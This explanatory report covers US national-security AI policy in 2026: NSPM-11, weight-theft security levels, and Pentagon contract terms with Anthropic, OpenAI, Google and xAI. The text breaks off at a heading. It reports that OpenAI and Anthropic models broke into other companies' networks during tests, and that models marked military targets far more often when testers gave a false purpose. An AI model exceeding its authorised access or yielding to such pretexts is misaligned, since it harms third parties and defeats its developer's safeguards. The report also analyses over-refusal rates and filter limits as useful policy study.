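President Trump turned the preference for several suppliers into policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others with national security work. It replaces a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. The administration argued in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* that the Biden policy had left the military dangerously dependent on single vendors.

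The most important provision for developers requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which military or intelligence staff depend, unless the government knows and approves. The same condition applies to material changes to the system.

A contract clause alone would give an agency weak protection against losing access to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer could switch the model off and dispute the contract afterwards. The agency would be safer with a copy of the weights on government machines, or on a cloud whose operator has no dispute with the agency, although it would still depend on the developer for the next version.

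The rule on changes could cause trouble even when the two sides get on well. Developers often update their models, sometimes to fix a security hole, and waiting for approval could delay the fix. The memorandum also does not define "prevent use of", so it is unclear whether a model that refuses a request breaks the rule.

As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. The requirement also covers subcontracts, so a developer could not avoid it by working through a partner such as Palantir. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, for example to test a model or share threat intelligence, but must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

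Other parts of the memorandum offer developers something:

- By 3 September, officials had to produce a plan for giving agencies enough computing power. It should include high-security AI computing facilities and a range for testing AI in national security work, if Congress provides the money.
- By 3 October, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to revise their buying procedures so that they could bring in the best models from several vendors quickly.
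- By the same date, they and the Energy Department had to set up partnerships with willing companies against theft. Possible help includes threat intelligence, staff vetting, joint attack exercises and better data centre security.

The memorandum does not require officials to publish the computing plan. High-security facilities could let a developer sell more work to agencies that currently lack the necessary machines, and test models on secret data without building a secure site itself. But the government would run the machines in these facilities or choose who does, so it would decide whose models get time on them.

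Trump also ordered the agencies to create shared exchanges for data and models, and a reserve of outside AI experts. He told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The memorandum forbids the use of AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, but the privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed the memorandum's commitment to constitutional rights as "lip service". Companies and citizens cannot sue to enforce any of it, so a developer that expected help against hackers and did not get it would have no claim.

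### National laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories own some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of data from physics, chemistry and materials experiments, much of which is not on the internet. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to connect the laboratories' computers, data and AI models on one platform. The following month the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These mostly express an intention to work together and leave the detailed terms for later.

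Memorandum 11 also requires the energy secretary to use the mission to develop AI for national security, partly through partnerships with companies.

The order that launched the mission leaves ownership of the results undecided and directs the department to write policies on it, as well as on licensing, trade secrets and commercial use. These policies must cover inventions from AI-directed experiments. Outside partners must pass vetting and follow rules on classified data, privacy and exports.

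The laboratories' standard agreements already show what such terms can look like. A company can usually use a laboratory's research facility for free if it wins a place on scientific merit and intends to publish. If it wants to keep the results to itself, it normally pays the full cost. EuroHPC is more generous, since the startup in Lyon could keep its results and pay nothing.

Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a government laboratory contributes staff, equipment or data, but no money. The company can usually own what its employees invent, and the government keeps a free licence to use those inventions for its own purposes. The partners can keep some results confidential for up to five years.

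AI-directed experiments fit these rules less well. Suppose a developer's model studies a laboratory's unpublished data and proposes a new battery material, which a robot at the laboratory then makes and tests. The developer supplied the model, but the laboratory supplied the data and the experiment. American patent law recognises only people as inventors, so the partners would also have to identify a person who conceived the invention. A developer would do well to settle these questions before connecting its model to the robot.

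Companies also help pay for the laboratories' computers. For two new machines at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, announced in October 2025, companies supply equipment and capital, the Department of Energy provides the site, and the two sides share the computing time. Under such a deal, the company as well as the department can withhold its contribution.

### Federal land for data centres

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Some already have power connections and land that the government once used for nuclear work. The department mainly provides land and help with permits, while private companies pay for construction.

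The Biden administration had planned to attach more conditions. Its January 2025 order would have required companies that built on federal land to supply enough new clean electricity to match their data centres' use. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, the same month the department chose the four sites.

A company that builds on federal land risks the government demanding better terms later, because the company can move its chips but not the building or the power lines. Even a long lease with a fixed rent would leave some risk, because the government also regulates power plants, environmental permits and chip exports.

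### Khlaaf's conflict-of-interest charge

The Pentagon says it asked the companies to forecast risks because they know what is coming. The contracts describe them as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft", and the forecasts are meant to help the military "avoid strategic surprise". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) also argued that working together would help the companies understand national security needs.

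Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks AI companies should not be the ones to tell the Pentagon how dangerous their models are, because they profit if it buys them. She wants independent assessors to do this instead. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race or human extinction. The prospect of an arms race gives the Pentagon a reason to buy more AI quickly, while a high rate of mistaken targets would be a reason to buy less.

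Khlaaf also questioned the companies' competence, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. Those disclosures show that the companies sometimes report embarrassing failures, although a break-in at another company would be hard to hide.

The Pentagon has good reason to ask the companies about their models, because outsiders usually cannot examine an unreleased model, but it has much less reason to rely on their answers. When DefenseScoop asked in 2025 how the Pentagon had vetted the four companies' models before making the awards, an official described the purpose of the contracts. Khlaaf noted that proper testing usually takes far longer than the Pentagon had spent on these awards, according to the AI Now Institute. The Pentagon had also recently halved its operational testing office.

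All five agencies that GAO questioned said they had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists, and some said they needed such experts to judge suppliers' proposals. The conflict of interest matters most when an agency relies on the company's own account, as it is likely to do if it lacks the experts to make an independent assessment.

The government has begun to build some capacity to test AI. Memorandum 11 requires the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence to develop standard testing methods. The AI Forge programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is for research on security and reliability that companies might not otherwise fund, and DARPA hopes that companies will then invest in the same problems (DARPA, 2026). Better tests would also let the Pentagon check companies' forecasts against what their models later do, and give less weight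 to a company that repeatedly misses failures its customers find.

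## Government help in protecting model weights from theft

A thief who copied a developer's private model weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards and without spending the billions of dollars that training can cost. Companies can keep out ordinary criminals on their own, but the best foreign intelligence services have tools that few companies can match. The developer's own government can help, but it expects something in return.

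### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND set out the usual scale for rating protection against weight theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and sorted attackers into five groups by their resources. Each level on the scale is the protection a developer needs against one group, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

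| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, insider threat programme, elite outside testers |
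| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal checks of key hardware |

In one of RAND's examples, experts estimate that an amateur attacking an ordinary technology company with level 1 protection has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model. For the most capable state, the estimate is more than 80%.

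RAND recommends two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. An attacker with an even chance of getting through each layer would get past two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% and eight layers 0.4%. But if one bribed employee can open four of the eight, the attacker only has to get through the other four, and its chance rises to 6%. This is why RAND recommends so much vetting and supervision of staff at the higher levels.

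At level 3, authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 relies on hardware instead, because a state may know of flaws in any software. Devices limit how much data can leave the system. Where possible, the developer also uses confidential computing, in which a processor keeps the weights encrypted except inside protected memory.

A cap on output works because weights are so large. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take 18 days to copy out at 1 megabyte a second, and almost five years at 10 kilobytes a second. But a popular service also sends out a lot of text. Writing to 10,000 users at once, at 50 words a second each, takes about 3 megabytes a second, and an attacker who took over all of that capacity could copy K3 in six days. A developer can therefore isolate a model much more easily if only its own researchers use it than if it sells access.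 Even at level 5, RAND leaves models in public use outside the completely isolated network and calls for research into better hardware to protect them.

The experts agreed on the lower security levels but not the higher ones. Some thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. RAND concluded that reaching level 5 was impossible in 2024 and would probably require help from the national security agencies. It did not intend the levels as a compliance standard.

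### A draft standard for level 5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turn level 5 into specific requirements. They belong to a non-profit task force whose technical group includes government specialists and security engineers from leading AI developers. They want developers to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of switching to level 5 within six months of deciding to.

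The draft would cut a developer's most sensitive research off from the internet. Within that isolated network, the weights would be kept in "enclaves", each inside a single facility, that run only tested and digitally signed code. Researchers could experiment more freely on the rest of the isolated network. At least two authorised people would have to be present in the secure areas at all times. Any transfer too large for the capped link would be carried on encrypted drives.

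Some protections for model weights take years to prepare because chip makers have to design security features into a processor before they manufacture it. Current products fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend partly on the host computer's main processor to protect their memory.

The single-facility rule would make it even harder to train one model across the smaller sites that the UAE's planners have discussed, because those sites would have to exchange most of their data on drives.

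### The reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below level 3. The rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to the Greek news site Protothema. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify it.

Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, as saying on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". In *Security*, an earlier talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3.

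Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights but that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment. It called protecting the most powerful models a national security matter that required government and industry to co-operate. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputes the rating in the published accounts.

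The exact level is uncertain because RAND does not certify companies and accounts of the report do not identify the assessors. The broader claim that a capable state could probably break in has better support. Anthropic had already admitted in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. A company below level 3 also lacks adequate protection against disgruntled employees, a threat which that level covers.

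Foreign governments also have a new reason to steal these models. In the same week, US officials disclosed that the two companies had developed software that could break some encryption standards, though the officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread.

OpenAI had already tightened its security. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported in 2025 that the company kept internal systems offline unless it had approved a connection, and let employees see only the projects they were cleared for.

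*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that with private investment, developers could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years. It estimates that level 5 would take at least five years and active government support, which puts it in 2031 or later, after the task force's target. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the paper's recommendations, and RAND sent it to independent reviewers for that reason.

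### What a state can add

A government can do several things for a developer that no security company can, but most of them are still proposals.

| Help | What the state can do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Share secret information about foreign attackers | Agencies have published some warnings; a regular channel for secret ones is a proposal |
| Background investigations | Look into matters closed to employers, and penalise applicants who lie | Available for staff on classified contracts; a proposal for others who handle weights |
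| Counter-intelligence | Track foreign spies and arrest suspects | Prosecutors have acted in individual cases; standing support is a proposal |
| Protected sites | Provide guarded buildings with legal protection for secrets | National laboratories work with developers on science; using such sites to secure the leading models is a proposal |
| Attack tests | Try to break in with the tools of an intelligence agency | A proposal |

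Memorandum 11 required agencies to set up partnerships on much of this with willing companies by October 2026, but the order does not show that any company has received help.

The clearest example of help the government has actually given is a public warning. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale and explained how to recognise the accounts involved, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. Developers could use the advice without giving anything in return. The warning does little to protect the weights themselves, though, because distillers send questions to a model through ordinary customer accounts.

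Governments usually keep their more useful intelligence secret. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for a threat fusion centre, where government and companies would pool what they know. For instance, an agency might learn that foreign hackers had broken into the supplier of a data centre's cooling equipment. The developer would need only the supplier's name and a date to start investigating, so the agency could often share these without revealing its source.

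In October 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI, alleging that he had hidden a recording device in an office where staff often discussed product plans and dealings with the government. The allegations remain unproven. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, cited the case as a sign of how far people would go to catch up with the United States. A company can search its offices and dismiss an employee, but only the state can make an arrest or investigate whether a foreign government was involved.

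Background checks best show the limits of private security. Thiergart and colleagues propose a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, followed by interviews and monitoring for the most sensitive posts. But a company can check only what the law lets an employer see, and the draft leaves open whether that is enough for level 5.

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important measure. A company can make theft harder but cannot threaten a foreign government with sanctions.

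### What the help costs a developer

Security clearances normally go only to US citizens, so how much a clearance requirement disrupts a developer depends on how many people need one. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are foreign citizens. If 30 people handle the weights directly and everyone else works through a restricted interface, the developer can fill those 30 posts with US citizens and little disruption. Some of RAND's experts thought the number of people with access had to fall to the low tens regardless of clearances, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

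Protecting research ideas would burden a developer far more than protecting weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that these ideas are spread across code, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. The device that prosecutors described at OpenAI would have picked up such ideas but could not have copied weights. If the government required clearances for everyone who knew such things, the developer in this example might have to keep most of its 400 foreign researchers away from its main work.

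Rules based on nationality can also have wider effects than the government intended. The US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models, which shut out Americans too, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*.

Security also slows research, whoever provides it. Rosen told the Financial Times that the stronger measures would carry a real economic cost, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Under the draft standard, a researcher could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. If testing and signing took half a day, someone who used to try ten changes to a model in a day could try two. If only one company accepted these limits, it would fall behind its competitors, which is an argument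 for requiring them of every company. Anne Neuberger, a former senior NSA official, told the Financial Times that developers should "frankly be required to do a lot more".

Government testers would learn how to break into a company's systems and where it keeps its weights, which they need to know to test its defences. They may also find out what its unreleased models can do. RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief in its analysis, and warns that developers will find security much harder in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. A developer could reduce this risk by having the testers attack a replica that holds worthless weights, though they would still learn how the developer's defences work.

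The last drawback is dependence on one state. If a developer repairs a flaw that government testers found, the repair lasts even if the two sides later fall out, but the developer could still lose access to a government site and its staff's clearances. If it moved its best model to a national laboratory and relied on 30 government-cleared employees to run it, the government could stop the work by suspending their clearances, without seizing the weights. Building another site and vetting new staff would take years, so the government could use the developer's dependence to demand better terms. Gekker and colleagues recommend long contracts and funding that lasts through changes of government. Such contracts would help with price and access to the site, but the government would probably keep its discretion over clearances.

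### Does protection lead to state control?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state-run security in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that private companies could not protect the most advanced AI from China, and that the government would have to take charge. He expected a national project by 2027 or 2028, with the main researchers working at a secure site. He thought the companies might stay private in name and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. By late 2026 the leading developers were still running their own research, although the dates he forecast had not passed.

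Others want much of the security of a government takeover without the takeover itself. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that the country should treat AI developers as strategic national assets, and that requiring them only to disclose their safety plans is not enough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to reach the top security level. Anthropic asked the White House in March 2025 for channels to share threat intelligence, faster clearances for the industry and new security standards for AI infrastructure. These requests would leave the company in charge of its models.

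There is a good economic case for public help. Suppose a security programme costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 2%. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, the programme is worth only $800 million to the company, so the company will not pay for it. If the theft would also cost the rest of the country $40 billion, the programme is worth $4 billion in total and should go ahead. The government could subsidise the programme or require it by law, and a subsidy would give the government a reason to ask for conditions.

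Opponents of a national project fear where those conditions could lead. The research group Forethought argued in 2024 against merging Western developers into one project, mainly because that would concentrate power. The concern applies less strongly to security help. An agency that guards the building and vets the staff already has much of what it would need to take over, and a foreign threat gives it a reason to ask for more control. Hersman, who wants closer co-operation, says trust between the government and AI companies was low after the June order, which she calls "seemingly punitive and arbitrary".

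Other industries have kept the two apart to varying degrees:

- The NSA offers defence contractors free cybersecurity services, including threat intelligence and scans for weaknesses. A contractor doesn't give the agency a say over its products in return.
- American nuclear plants employ their own guards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the threat they must withstand and stages mock attacks at least every three years. Private companies still run the plants, though the commission can order one to shut down.
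- Until July 2023 the government checked workers at high-risk chemical plants against its terrorist database. Congress then let the programme's legal authority expire and the checks stopped, though the plants continued to operate.
- Companies that do secret defence work own their factories, but depend on the state for clearances and for permission to export weapons.

A RAND study of the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that security regimes need capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks and a way to enforce them. None of these requires the government to decide what a plant produces or whom a hospital treats.

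The comparison with defence contractors is less encouraging for AI developers. The Pentagon has great influence over Lockheed Martin, but most of it comes from being the main customer and from export law, and would remain if the security help stopped. The government has less influence as a customer over AI companies, which have millions of other customers. But export controls already apply to these companies and would still apply if they refused security help, since the June order did not depend on the government having protected Anthropic's weights.

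How much control a developer keeps over its model depends heavily on the kind of help it accepts. It can accept warnings and test attacks and keep full control, much as defence contractors and nuclear operators keep control of their businesses. Staff vetting gives the government a say over who does the work. Keeping the weights at a government site gives up the most control, because an agency with physical possession of them might be able to keep using the model after the developer objects.

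Two ideas in the draft standard could limit this. It adopts the US intelligence agencies' building rules but lets the company's security chief approve the site. It also requires two people, at least one of them a specially vetted custodian, to authorise any sensitive operation on the weights, and suggests splitting the cryptographic keys so that neither can act alone. If the custodians worked for the developer, government guards could protect the building without being able to run the model. The guards could still lock the developer out, so the developer would need to keep and protect a second copy at a site the government did not control.

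## Clauses on what the government may do with the model

A military agreement also needs a permitted-use clause, which sets out what the agency may do with the developer's model. The clause can forbid specific uses by name, allow any lawful use, or require the agency to follow particular laws and policies. A developer can also keep technical control of the model rather than rely on the wording alone. Most agreements combine several of these limits.

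| Limit | Who interprets it | Who can see a breach | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named prohibition, such as "no mass domestic surveillance" | Both sides, then a court or whoever the agreement names for disputes | The agency; the developer only if it can inspect use | The developer, by going to court or ending the agreement |
| "Any lawful use" | The government's lawyers, and a court if someone can sue | The agency, its inspector general and committees of Congress | The agency, Congress or a court |
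| Reference to existing law and policy | The government's lawyers first, though the developer can dispute their reading | The agency; the developer only if it can inspect use | The developer, but the agency may be able to change the policy |
| Technical limits | The developer, when it sets them | The developer, through logs, filters and its own cleared staff | The developer, at once, unless the agreement forbids it |

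A clause that bans a particular use of the model has to define that use. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Two lawyers acting in good faith could therefore disagree about whether a ban covers a drone that picks its own target inside an area an officer has approved. The developer also has to detect breaches, which is hard on a classified network. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

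Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government's lawyers decide doubtful cases, and the developer has no rule of its own to enforce. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a comment on procurement law, points out that this wording shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. Some developers may like that, since they no longer have to police their customer.

If the agreement cites an existing policy by date, that version still binds the agency after the policy changes. If it only requires compliance with "Department policy", the Pentagon can loosen the limit by rewriting the policy.

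Technical limits work even if nobody admits a breach. In a hosted deployment, the model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and separate filter programs check requests and answers. The developer can also train the model to refuse some requests, and its engineers with security clearances can look at classified work that other staff cannot see.

Refusals are probably the least dependable of these limits. The evaluation company Vals AI asked leading models to mark military targets in battlefield images, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 did so in 36% of responses to a plain request, and in 82% when the testers added a false claim about the purpose. No filter blocked any response. The models' behaviour also changed between versions. On satellite images, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 marked at least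 one target in 6% of responses, while Opus 5.5, released less than a year later, did so in 92%. The rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. An agency that updates its model could therefore gain or lose a limit without any change to its contract, although the versions on classified networks may behave differently from those Vals tested.

Even a good filter cannot detect how an answer is used after it leaves the developer's servers. If an officer asks for a list of the vehicles in a photograph and then types that list into a targeting program, the developer sees only a request to describe a photograph.

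### The talks with Anthropic

In the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a memorandum dated 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He also said the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Much of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and thought the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not behave as its users intend. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.

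Anthropic was then negotiating an amendment for classified networks. On 26 February Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused the Pentagon's terms. He said that Anthropic's contracts had never included two uses and should not include them now:

- Mass domestic surveillance. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but warned that AI can turn scattered data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". Where such surveillance is legal, he argued, that is only because the law has not caught up.
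- Fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. He accepted that these might one day be critical to national defence, but called today's AI systems "simply not reliable enough". Anthropic had offered to work on their reliability with the Pentagon, which had not accepted.

He objects to the weapons because of the present state of the technology, so better models could remove that objection, but they would strengthen his objection to surveillance.

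According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, designate it a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence. He called the last two threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

Pentagon officials said the dispute was over whether a private company could dictate terms to the department, which they believed should handle national security within the law, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). One official told Axios, "We are in the business of warfighting," and officials denied any intention to spy on Americans.

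*“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes a more practical reason that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave CNBC in November. He said Anthropic's terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Most of the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, so a model they could not use for that work was no good to them.

Michael's list goes well beyond Amodei's two limits. Michael may have had in mind Anthropic's general rules, announced on 8 October, which forbid using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software. But in February Amodei was defending two exceptions to a contract under which the military already used Claude for operational planning. On 5 March he added, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), that operational decisions belong to the military and that his exceptions concerned only "high-level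 usage areas". A court later released emails between the two men. According to *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026), they show a fight over guardrails rather than access.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, and the two sides have been in court since.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after publicly backing Anthropic's stand. OpenAI says it has three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. On 28 February it published part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then adds some limits.

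The published limits are narrower than the red lines. Under the contract, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, so the clause forbids nothing if none of these requires it. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every strike.

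OpenAI relies on technical limits to close this gap. The Pentagon reaches the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI does not install them on "edge" devices, such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need such a device. The argument is good for a weapon that has to work without a radio link but weaker for one that stays connected, because a model in a data centre could choose the target and another program could steer the weapon.

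The original surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", consistent with a list of laws. It would allow monitoring with some constraints, and perhaps any monitoring of information that a company sells openly, since that might not count as private. Axios noted that this left purchased location, browsing and financial data "up for grabs".

Altman went back to Michael to rework the text, and on 2 March OpenAI published two additions. One bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The other states that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without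 a new agreement.

Naming bought data is a real improvement, but several of the other words leave room for argument:

- "Intentionally" and "deliberate" may not cover Americans whose data an analyst comes across while looking for a foreigner.
- "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something that continues over time, so a single search might fall outside them.
- The contract says that the Department "understands" the limit in this way, which is weaker than a direct prohibition.
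- The ban on intelligence agencies does not obviously cover the intelligence staff of an ordinary military command.

These points of wording matter because government lawyers have won much broader powers from smaller ambiguities. After 2001 the law let the FBI demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court accepted that this covered the phone records of nearly everyone in the United States, and the public learned of it only in 2013.

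OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 by date for the rule on testing, but gives no date for the policies that require human control. That could soon matter, because President Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September.

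The same memorandum says companies must not be able to "prevent use of" a military system. This rule may threaten OpenAI's technical limits more than its written ones, because OpenAI's filters exist to prevent some uses. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over the filters but has not published the clause that gives it this right. If a filter blocks a lawful request, it is not clear whether that clause or "all lawful purposes" prevails. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, which would cover written limits as well. The memorandum refers to companies that repeatedly act against its policies, so a company that states a limit openly and keeps to its contract has a decent argument that it is not one of them.

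### Google, xAI and the employees who objected

Google extended its agreement to classified networks in late April. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), which relies on another outlet's single unnamed source, reports that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) adds that Google reportedly has no veto over how they are used. Knowledge Hub Media's *The Pentagon’s New AI Deal with Google*, a much weaker source, reports that the contract also describes the technology as not intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. If so, that wording describes the parties' intentions and may not forbid anything.

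According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, Google told Reuters that it was offering access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms". But Tom's Hardware reports that the agreement also requires Google to help modify its AI. If this includes the filters, Google has less technical control than OpenAI claims to have.

Much less is known about xAI's terms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* confirms that the company has a deal to run Grok on classified systems. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", so xAI presumably accepted that term.

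In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. In April 2026 more than 560 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. News that Google had signed such a deal with the Pentagon came out hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

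The employees may have had less influence this time because the Pentagon already had agreements with OpenAI and xAI, so a refusal by Google would have stopped very little. The employees may still have influenced particular projects. Tom's Hardware reports that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

OpenAI's staff had more success. Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter during the dispute, according to Townhall. The Decoder reports that OpenAI employees questioned the deal in public while some users cancelled their accounts and moved to Claude. The new surveillance wording followed within days. Altman admitted that the company should not have rushed the announcement, which he said "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The employees asked for better wording in a deal their company wanted to keep,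 which is easier to grant than a request to refuse the deal. Their influence is hard to separate from that of the customers who left.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

A contract can permit a use that the model still refuses to carry out. P00003, the disputed modification to OpenAI's agreement, included a request for models with "minimal refusal rates" in national security work. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company had never agreed to this and that the Pentagon had removed it from a draft after OpenAI objected.

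The government has changed its account more than once. Its lawyer confirmed the document, then withdrew the confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested to The Intercept that there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the real agreement. Later a Pentagon representative said that no active contract contains the phrase, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI*. The word "active" leaves open whether an earlier version did. OpenAI's denial is specific and the Pentagon now supports it, so it may well be true, but neither has released an unredacted final text to confirm it.

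Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have a more innocent meaning, because a cautious commercial model may refuse an analyst's legitimate request, such as one for a summary of a captured bomb-making manual.

Suppose military users send 100,000 requests a day, of which 50 cross one of the developer's red lines. The developer's filter blocks 45 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, or about 1,000. Roughly 96% of all refusals are then mistakes, and the Pentagon would be right to complain. But if the agreement capped refusals at 200 a day, the developer could meet the cap either by building a more accurate filter or by loosening the one it has. Loosening it is quicker but lets more of the 50 through. Capping only wrongful refusals would avoid this problem, if the two sides could agree on which refusals were wrong.

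The Pentagon also wants more information about safeguards. Guidance from October on "unbiased AI" lets contracting officials ask developers for their use policies and details of the controls that affect a model's answers. Developers have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that seems to break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The guidance is about truthfulness and ideological neutrality, but an official might try to use it to challenge a refusal they thought was ideological.

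### One search under each clause

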